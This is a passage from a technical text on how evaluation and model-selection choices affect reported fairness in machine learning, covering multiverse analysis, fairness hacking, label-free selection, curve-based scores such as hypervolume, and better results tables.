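Even with a fixed model, the person who evaluates it can choose which groups to compare and which people to include. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) measured how much such choices matter in *One Model Many Scores*. They used multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of a list of reasonable decisions and records all the results. Using US census data, they trained models to predict who has public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as whether to group ages into bands, produced 61,440 combinations.

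They then evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing any of its predictions. The evaluations differed in whether they compared all racial groups separately or the white majority with everyone else, whether they included certain small groups, and whether they used the full test data or one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles. The fairness gap was the larger of the two equalised odds gaps, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the largest and smallest fairness gaps differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 0.638 under the standard evaluation and zero under another.

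Very small groups probably explain much of this spread. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. It has only a handful of people in the test data, so its true positive rate can easily be 0% or 100%, and the largest difference between groups then depends on those few people. The spread would probably be much smaller in an evaluation with hundreds of cases per group. But merging small groups into one "minority" category can hide real harm to one of them.

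The way the researchers split the data also had a large effect. Whether they kept the proportions of outcomes, racial groups or both the same in the training and test data accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the gap between models. The choice among four learning algorithms accounted for less than 1% on its own. Part of the split's effect may be due to chance in which members of tiny groups ended up in the test data.

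Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for deliberately choosing an evaluation that makes an unfair model look fair. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare it to p-hacking, where a scientist tries many analyses and reports only the statistically significant results. They distinguish "intra-metric" hacking, which keeps one fairness measure and changes the protected attributes, from "inter-metric" hacking, which keeps the attributes and searches for a favourable measure. Under the accuracy-floor rule, a researcher can also exploit the choice of floor, since the invented methods from earlier swapped ranks between floors of 98% and 95%.

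For intra-metric hacking, Meding and Hagendorff suggest tools developed against p-hacking, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. One of their datasets, on medical spending, has 134 yes-or-no attributes. Testing them all at the usual 5% level would produce about seven false alarms on average, even if the model treated every group equally. The correction lowers the threshold to about 0.04%.

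But the correction assumes that false alarms are the main danger. A company that wants to report no discrimination benefits from a stricter threshold, and it could add irrelevant attributes to make a real gap harder to detect. Meding and Hagendorff recognise that the desired result may be either a gap or no gap, and they consider protection against inter-metric hacking to be still at an early stage.

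### Selecting without group labels

Everything so far assumes that the developer knows which group each person in the validation data belongs to. Often the developer doesn't, because people decline to say or the law discourages asking. The developer can instead estimate each person's probability of belonging to a group, for example from their name and address. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) warns that using these probabilities in place of true labels biases the measured disparities, sometimes substantially, and offers ways to estimate that bias.

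Antigone, Veldanda and colleagues' method, needs no information about groups. It trains several ordinary classifiers. For each one, it uses the validation cases the classifier gets wrong as a stand-in for the disadvantaged group and those the classifier gets right as a stand-in for the advantaged group. It then chooses the classifier with the greatest distance between the average inputs of the two sets. The developer uses that classifier's stand-in groups to select a debiased model.

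The stand-in groups are mixtures. Let α be the share of the stand-in advantaged group who really belong to the disadvantaged group, and β the share of the stand-in disadvantaged group who really belong to the advantaged one. If r₁ and r₀ are the true rates for the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, the measured gap is

[(1 − α)r₁ + αr₀] − [βr₁ + (1 − β)r₀] = (1 − α − β)(r₁ − r₀)

The measured gap is then a fixed fraction of the true gap, so the model with the smallest measured gap also has the smallest true gap. On CelebA, men made up 4% of the blond people the ordinary classifier classified correctly and 65% of those it got wrong. This gives α = 0.04 and β = 0.35, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 6. Differences between candidates shrink by the same factor, but the sampling error doesn't, so the developer needs roughly 2.7 times as much data to tell two models apart.

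The formula assumes that people placed in the wrong stand-in group are a random sample of their true group. This is unlikely because classifiers tend to make mistakes on difficult cases, such as badly lit photographs. Part of the measured gap may therefore be a difference between hard and easy photographs. Veldanda and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't strictly meet the assumption.

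They tested Antigone on CelebA with JTT, which trains a model and then retrains it with extra weight on its mistakes. The table gives the true equal opportunity gap on test data for models selected with stand-in groups and with real group labels:

| Validation accuracy | Gap with stand-in groups | Gap with real labels |
|---|---|---|
| 94–95% | 30.1 points | 30.4 points |
| 93–94% | 26.4 points | 22.7 points |
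| 92–93% | 20.2 points | 16.9 points |
| 91–92% | 16.3 points | 10.1 points |
| 90–91% | 13.1 points | 6.8 points |

The ordinary model had a gap of 46.4 points at 95.8% accuracy, so selecting with stand-in groups is far better than making no attempt at fairness. But real labels help more as the accuracy limit loosens, and in the lowest band they nearly halve the remaining gap. For demographic parity, the two kinds of label gave almost identical results.

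Antigone handles only two groups. It works less well when the ordinary classifier already treats them almost equally, because the classifier's mistakes then reveal less about group membership. A developer who uses Antigone still needs some real group labels to measure the remaining gap.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection is the untouched test data described in the first section. It works only if the developer measures just the selected model on it and doesn't go back to choose another. Setting this data aside leaves fewer cases for validation, which makes the choice of model less reliable. In the first example, halving the number of positives in each group raises the standard error from 3.1 points to 4.4.

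Nested validation uses scarce data more fully. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts, sets one aside and selects a model by cross-validation on the other four. The developer then tests the selected model on the part set aside, and repeats the process until each part has been the test data. With 30 candidates and five folds at both levels, this takes 750 training runs, plus five to retrain the selected models. The result describes the selection procedure rather than one particular model, because each round may select a different setting.

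Intervals let readers judge whether a difference is larger than the noise. Barrainkua and colleagues also calculate the joint uncertainty in accuracy and the fairness gap, using each group's confusion table. To compare two methods, the researcher first decides what difference is too small to matter, perhaps one point of accuracy and two points of the gap. The calculation then gives the probability that the methods are equivalent in practice and the probability that each one is better on both measures. Many published rankings would probably become ties, a more useful result for a developer choosing between methods.

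A developer can also add a safety margin to the accuracy floor by requiring evidence that a model's true accuracy is above it. It is most efficient to test the candidate and the vanilla model on the same people, since their errors partly cancel out. Suppose that among 1,000 people, only the vanilla model classifies 60 correctly and only model C classifies another 20 correctly. The standard error of C's distance from the 95% floor is then about 0.9 points, so C would have to exceed the floor by about 1.4 points to pass at the usual 5% level. C fails because it exceeds the floor by only 0.2 points, while model B exceeds it by 2.2 points and would probably pass. The margin protects accuracy, but here it raises the selected model's gap from 6 points to 9. More validation data would allow a smaller margin and so reduce this increase.

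Fixing the rule in advance takes almost no computation. A researcher can write down the floor share, the fairness gap, the groups, the search ranges and the fallback before training any models, and ideally register the plan with a neutral party, as Meding and Hagendorff suggest. The guarantee from Hays and colleagues also depends on fixing the training procedure and the stopping threshold beforehand. But the plan may turn out to be unsuitable, for example if a constant classifier passes the floor. The researcher can then report results under both the original rule and a revised one, and explain the change.

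## One number or the whole curve

Single-number reporting presents each method by one selected model or one score. This saves space and makes methods easy to compare, but it leaves out most of the experiment, even when the researcher fixes the selection rule in advance, searches fairly and measures on fresh data. If a method produced 25 candidates, the reader sees only one. How much this omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know.

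### What one selected model is good for

A bank that screens applicants runs one model at a time. An entry such as "80% accuracy, 6-point gap" describes a system the bank could use, while a curve leaves it to choose among several. But the entry suits only a bank that shares the researcher's accuracy floor. A bank that could accept a 2% loss in accuracy would need a different row, which a table with one model per method doesn't include.

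Some systems can also move along the curve after training. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* introduces GFB, which trains a model once and then adjusts each group's cut-off to keep the gap within a ceiling set by the developer. On CelebA, an adjustment took about 0.05 seconds, whereas two rival methods needed 37 and 76 minutes to train a model for each new setting. If a regulator tightens its guidelines, the owner of such a system can comply without retraining, so the whole curve describes what the system can do.

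Selection is more useful when an experiment varies something besides the trade-off setting. Jung and colleagues' paper on missing group labels plots accuracy and the fairness gap against the share of training examples that have group labels, from 100% down to 10% on UTKFace and 1% on CelebA. It covers three debiasing methods and several ways of handling the missing labels, and each point is one selected model. Showing whole curves instead would take dozens of lines per dataset, which few readers could follow. Large surveys have the same problem. Chen and colleagues' study of eight methods on 44 tasks, for example, would need 44 plots.

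The floor is also useful because, without one, a table of smallest gaps would fill up with constant classifiers, which nobody would deploy. This argument for a floor is strongest when the floor applies to balanced accuracy.

### What the number leaves out

A fairness gap on its own doesn't show how much accuracy a method gave up to reach it. Jung and colleagues print the accuracy beside the gap in both of their papers, which helps, but the rule still ranks methods by the gap alone. In the FairDRO results on CelebA, PL ranks first although its accuracy is more than seven points below MFD's, and a reader who scans for the bold figure will miss this.

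Jung and colleagues partly answered this objection on COMPAS by plotting full trade-off curves for CGL, their way of filling in missing group labels. The plot compares CGL with only one alternative, both combined with one debiasing method (MFD), when 10% of the examples have group labels. The objection still applies to their COMPAS results for two other debiasing methods and for other shares of labelled examples.

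In the FairDRO paper, Jung and colleagues put the trade-off curves for four datasets in the main text and a table of the selected models in an appendix. This arrangement is better because readers see the curves first and can then look up exact figures. On UTKFace, for example, the curves led them to acknowledge that MFD is competitive and reaches higher accuracy than FairDRO, whereas the table alone would suggest that FairDRO clearly wins.

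The 95% floor is arbitrary, but an arbitrary convention that everyone follows is better than a floor that each author picks after seeing the results. It is also easy to check whether the choice matters, because applying floors of 90% and 98% to the existing candidates takes no further training. If the same method wins at all three floors, the choice of 95% did not determine the winner.

When two methods' curves cross, neither is best overall, so a table that names a winner is right only for the floor it uses. "Smallest gap at a 95% floor" is still a true and useful statement, provided that the author doesn't shorten it to "fairest method" in the abstract. In the experiment with seven selection rules, each of the four methods won at least once, so the shortened claim could have been made for any of them.

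Authors can also tune their search to the selection rule. Suppose a rival method has two candidates, one with 83% accuracy and a 10-point gap, and the other with 79% accuracy and a 6-point gap. With a floor of 79.8%, only the first qualifies, so the reported gap is 10 points. A finer search would probably have found a model just above the floor with a gap of about 7 points, so about 3 points of the reported gap come from the coarse search. An author who searches densely around the floor for a new method and sparsely for its rivals gains an advantage that readers can't see in the table. Using equal search grids reduces this problem, but replacing the floor with another measure doesn't, because authors can tune to any measure they know in advance.

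### The area under the curve

Han and colleagues wanted a score that compares methods without selecting a model. They use the area under the performance–fairness curve, which is the trade-off curve with fairness plotted as a score, so that higher is better on both axes. If neighbouring models on the curve have accuracies a₁ < a₂ and fairness scores f₁ and f₂, the strip between them adds

(a₂ − a₁) × (f₁ + f₂) / 2

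The three INLP models in the first section illustrate the calculation. The strip from 29.8% to 53.8% accuracy has an area of 24.0 × 87.5 = 2,100, and the strip from 53.8% to 81.4% has an area of 27.6 × 68.7 = 1,896. Together they cover 40.0% of a 100-by-100 square. Han and colleagues report 39.8 for INLP, so they probably used a very similar calculation.

The area under the curve is closely related to distance to the optimum. A line from the ideal point to the curve, moved from one end of the curve to the other, sweeps out the part of the ideal area that the method doesn't reach. The line's length at each angle is the distance to the optimum of the point it touches. A method with a larger area under its curve therefore leaves a smaller region unfilled. Moving the ideal point from the vanilla model's accuracy to 100% adds the same region for every method, so it can't change their ranking by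 area, but it can change which points are selected by distance to the optimum.

On Bias in Bios, the areas are:

| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| DADV | 44.5 |
| A-ADV | 44.0 |
| ADV | 43.6 |
| INLP | 39.8 |

The curves for DADV and A-ADV overlap so much that it is hard to tell by eye which is better, but Han and colleagues conclude from the areas under them that DADV is slightly better overall. If the curves span about 52 points of accuracy, as INLP's does, DADV's lead of 0.5 in area is about one point of fairness on average. The order of the top three is uncertain, because the areas are reported without a standard deviation and the fairness of the selected adversarial models often varied by several points between runs. INLP's deficit of about nine points of average fairness is much more convincing.

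An area is a single number, so it hides where a method does well. It also counts models too inaccurate to deploy. In the INLP calculation, more than half of the area comes from accuracies below 54%, on a task where the vanilla model is about 82% accurate. A method can therefore raise its score through slight improvements in a range that has no practical use. The straight lines between models also give a method credit for combinations of accuracy and fairness that none of its models achieves.

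Han and colleagues' partial area leaves out the useless range of the curve. A researcher can restrict the area to models above a minimum accuracy (49% in their illustration), above a minimum fairness, or within a maximum distance of the optimum. But the researcher then has to choose a floor again. The table gives partial areas for the two invented methods from earlier sections, with the vanilla model added to both curves. Each area is divided by the width of its range to give the average fairness score over that range.

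| Accuracies counted | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 76% to 84% | **92.9** | 92.0 |
| 79.8% to 84% | 90.1 | **90.2** |
| 82% to 84% | 87.4 | **88.2** |

The first method has the better partial area when it is measured over the widest accuracy range, and the second does over the narrowest. At the usual 95% floor of 79.8%, their partial areas are almost equal, although the first method is a full point better under the accuracy-floor rule. That rule uses only the best gap above the floor, whereas the partial area also includes the second method's strong model at 83%. The partial area suits a reader who knows the lowest acceptable accuracy but might choose any model above it.

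### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is a similar score from the study of problems with several goals. With two goals, the researcher picks a reference point that is worse than the models on both measures and draws a rectangle from it to each model. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. The top edge of this region is a staircase instead of a set of sloping lines, so a method gets credit only for combinations of accuracy and fairness that at least one of its models matches or beats.

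With a reference point of 70% accuracy and a 20-point gap, model C, which has 80% accuracy and a 6-point gap, has a rectangle of 10 × 14 = 140 square points. With the vanilla model again included in both pools, the first invented method covers 193 square points and the second covers 174. If the reference point moves to 81% accuracy, the areas shrink to 21 and 22, and the second method has the larger area. A reference point close to the curves therefore acts much like an accuracy floor. One far below the curves in accuracy adds a long strip to each method's area. The strip's height depends only on the method's smallest gap, so it favours whichever method has the single fairest model.

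The experiments with GFB use a formula to place this point. They first rescale accuracy and the demographic parity gap to run from 0 to 1 between the extreme results of all the methods and runs. The reference point is then

accuracy = −1 / (N − 1), gap = 1 + 1 / (N − 1)

where N is the largest number of models on any method's trade-off curve in a single run. With ten settings per method, N is at most 10, so the point lies at least one ninth beyond the worst corner.

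The experiments also report an inverted hypervolume, which puts the reference point beyond the best corner and draws rectangles from there to each model. Poor models produce large rectangles, so smaller is better. The table compares GFB with FairBiNN, which trains separate parts of a neural network for accuracy and for fairness:

| Dataset | Hypervolume: FairBiNN | GFB | Inverted: FairBiNN | GFB |
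|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.692 | **0.820** | 0.383 | **0.227** |
| UTKFace | **0.888** | 0.858 | 0.258 | **0.101** |
| Adult | 0.755 | **0.801** | 0.351 | **0.251** |
| COMPAS | **0.841** | 0.816 | 0.216 | **0.140** |

The two scores favor different methods on UTKFace and COMPAS, and neither is enough to identify the better method without the plotted curves. FairBiNN reaches smaller gaps than GFB on these datasets, which adds to its hypervolume, but over the range both methods cover, GFB is often at least as accurate. Some of FairBiNN's settings also produce poor models, which enlarge its inverted hypervolume. Poor settings matter less to a developer who can test every model and discard the bad ones than to one who can train only once or twice.

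The hypervolume rankings could have depended on the reference point, so the calculation was repeated with 30 values of N − 1 between 2 and 80. The rankings stayed the same on CelebA and Adult and changed only a little on the other two datasets. That is reassuring for this comparison, but the rescaling remains a weakness because adding a method with one very inaccurate model would stretch the accuracy scale and push the reference point further from all the curves. Doubling every gap, along with the reference point, would double every area and leave the ranking unchanged.

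GFB's results also show that authors can tune a method to an area measure. For GFB and an older method, FairBayes, the model with the largest hypervolume on validation data was selected, while for two other rivals, EPO and YOTO, the model with the lowest loss was selected. For YOTO, the stated reason is that measuring the hypervolume after every pass through the training data would take too much computation. Part of GFB's lead over EPO and YOTO may come from selecting it with the same measure that later ranks it.

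Every hypervolume here also depends on the demographic parity gap, so a method that equalises true positive rates could do that very well and still have a small hypervolume.

### Several floors or bands

A researcher who can't print every curve can approximate each one with a table of the smallest gap at several floors, such as 99%, 98%, 95% and 90% of the vanilla model's accuracy. For the two invented methods, the table would show that the winner changes twice, which a single row can't show. Each entry should also give the selected model's accuracy, since a model chosen at a 90% floor may keep 97%.

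Models can also be grouped by fairness instead of filtered by accuracy. In *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the original model's decisions each debiasing method changes. Comparing methods this way makes sense only between models of similar fairness and accuracy, so they sorted models into four fairness bands, with boundaries at the quartiles of one existing method's scores, and plotted accuracy against the share of changed predictions within each band. Their method, COMMOD, changed fewer predictions at similar accuracy, although the difference was small in the least fair band.

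The boundaries are as arbitrary as an accuracy floor, and they depend on the results of one competing method. Di Gennaro and colleagues repeated the analysis with other boundaries to check that their conclusion still held. Researchers who use a 95% floor could likewise repeat their analysis with other floors.

### One confusion matrix per group

Several floors still commit the reader to the author's fairness measure. Han and colleagues suggest publishing each group's confusion table, or confusion matrix, with one count for every pairing of true class and predicted class. With G groups and C classes, this takes

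G × C² numbers

The hypothetical lender example, with two groups and two classes, has eight confusion counts, all of which are in the first section's confusion table. For UTKFace, with four groups and three age bands, there are 36. For Bias in Bios there are 4 × 28² = 3,136, which is too many for a printed page but easily fits in a file. Han and colleagues compare this with roughly 40,000 test examples and 100 million model parameters.

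All existing group fairness metrics derive from such matrices, which is how the software library *fairlib* calculates them. A reader who prefers equalised odds to demographic parity, or the largest gap to the average, can calculate the preferred metric without asking the author. Because the matrices contain counts, the reader can also estimate the sampling error and see which groups are too small to support a conclusion. Among the Bias in Bios training biographies with group labels, only 221 belong to rappers, and about 1% of those, or two biographies, belong to one of the two groups of women. An average over groups and classes gives the true positive rate for this group of rappers the same weight as a rate based on thousands of professors.

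The detail also helps when two models are unfair in different ways. Han and colleagues compare two versions of a model from the same ordinary training run, one after five passes through the data and one after nine. For DJs, the earlier version has higher true positive rates overall, but its results differ by both gender and home country, while the later version's differ mainly by gender. For paralegals, the earlier version is fairer but much less accurate. A single fairness score would rank one version above the other and hide these differences.

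Confusion matrices describe decisions at only one cut-off, so a reader can't use them to check calibration or try a different threshold. They cover only the groups that the author chose. Very small counts may also reveal something about identifiable people, in which case the author may have to merge groups. To show the whole curve, the author has to publish matrices for every candidate, not just the selected model. Thirty candidates on Bias in Bios would take about 94,000 numbers, which is still a small file.

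### What a reader needs to be told

Han and colleagues also propose a checklist for reporting a fairness measure. It asks for:

- the composition of the dataset, including the number of examples for each combination of class and group
- the rate that the measure compares, such as the true positive rate
- the unit (score, gap or ratio)
- the method of combining groups, with a reason
- the method of combining classes, with a reason

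A reader could reconstruct the fairness measure from these items, but not how the model was selected. An author could report them all without stating the accuracy floor, the candidate pool or the data used to choose the model.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark of ten debiasing methods, lists four further differences that can make results incomparable. The first is the stage at which a method acts. A company that bought a finished model can't use a method that changes the training data, and a method that adjusts a model's decisions may need to know every applicant's group.

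The researcher must also choose how to define the groups. A study may compare two broad groups, compare every combination of attributes, or treat each attribute separately. A model can treat women and men equally, and black and white people equally, yet treat black women worse than everyone else. Only comparing every combination would reveal this, but it leaves fewer people in each group.

Fairness definitions also differ, and a method designed for one definition has an advantage when a table uses that definition. ABCFair's measure divides each group's rate by the overall rate and takes the largest departure from 1. The hypothetical lender's classifier has true positive rates of 90% and 70% for the two groups, and 82% overall. It scores 0.15 on ABCFair's measure, but its equal opportunity gap is 20 points.

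Finally, researchers differ in whether they measure fairness on final decisions or on scores. Suppose a model gives everyone in one group a score of 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49. The average scores differ by only 0.02, but with a cut-off of 0.5, the model approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. A bank that automates its decisions needs to compare decisions, while one that passes scores to a loan officer may care more about the scores.

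Defrance and colleagues could measure the same model in 42 ways by combining seven definitions of fairness, three ways of forming groups and two kinds of output. They also question the labels behind the accuracy figures. One of their datasets covers 856 students and has both people's predictions of how each student would do at school, which are probably biased, and the actual outcomes. They train on the predictions and test on the outcomes, so a model's measured accuracy doesn't fall merely because it disagrees with a biased prediction. Few datasets allow this, but an author can at least state where the labels came from.

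The FairDRO paper and the GFB experiments use the same datasets for different tasks, so their results don't belong in the same column of a table. On CelebA, the task is to predict blond hair in the FairDRO paper and whether annotators found a face attractive in the GFB experiments. On UTKFace, the FairDRO paper compares four ethnic groups across three age bands, and the GFB experiments compare women and men on whether they are 30 or older.

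### A results table with the missing information

The following example applies these points to the two invented methods. Its test figures differ slightly from the validation figures in earlier sections, as they would in practice.

- **Data:** 20,000 loan applicants, half from each group, of whom 60% repaid in both groups. The split is 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test.
- **Pool:** five trade-off settings for the first method and three for the second, with one training run each.
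- **Selection:** smallest gap on validation data, at floors of 98% and 95% of the vanilla model's validation accuracy (84%). If no candidate passes, the table reports the vanilla model and marks the failure.
- **Measures:** standard accuracy on final decisions, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups.
- **Spread:** 95% intervals for sampling error in the test data. They don't include variation between training runs.

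| Floor | Model | Candidates that pass | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Constant ("yes" to all) | – | 60.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| none | Vanilla | – | 83.8 ± 1.1 | 18.4 ± 2.2 | 74.6 ± 1.9 |
| 98% | First method (A) | 1 of 5 | 83.2 ± 1.1 | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 75.9 ± 1.9 |
| 98% | Second method (F) | 1 of 3 | 82.7 ± 1.2 | 10.8 ± 2.3 | 77.3 ± 1.8 |
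| 95% | First method (C) | 3 of 5 | 79.7 ± 1.2 | 7.0 ± 2.5 | 76.2 ± 1.9 |
| 95% | Second method (G) | 2 of 3 | 79.5 ± 1.2 | 7.4 ± 2.5 | 75.8 ± 1.9 |

A conventional table would contain only the vanilla model and the two rows at the 95% floor, with the first method's 7.0 in bold. This table also shows that the first method's lead of 0.4 points is far smaller than the sampling error, and that the first method had more candidates to choose from. At the 98% floor, the second method leads by 3.8 points, which is probably a real difference.

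The last column is a reason to doubt the looser floor. Moving from F to C narrows the gap by 3.8 points, but the worse-served group's accuracy is 1.1 points lower, a difference that could be chance. The better-served group's accuracy (the worst-group figure plus the gap) falls from 88.1% to 83.2%. The table shows no sign that either group gains, so the smaller gap looks like levelling down.

Model B doesn't appear because neither floor selects it, though many people might prefer it to any of these. A file of only 72 numbers, giving the confusion matrices of the vanilla model and all eight candidates, would let readers find it.
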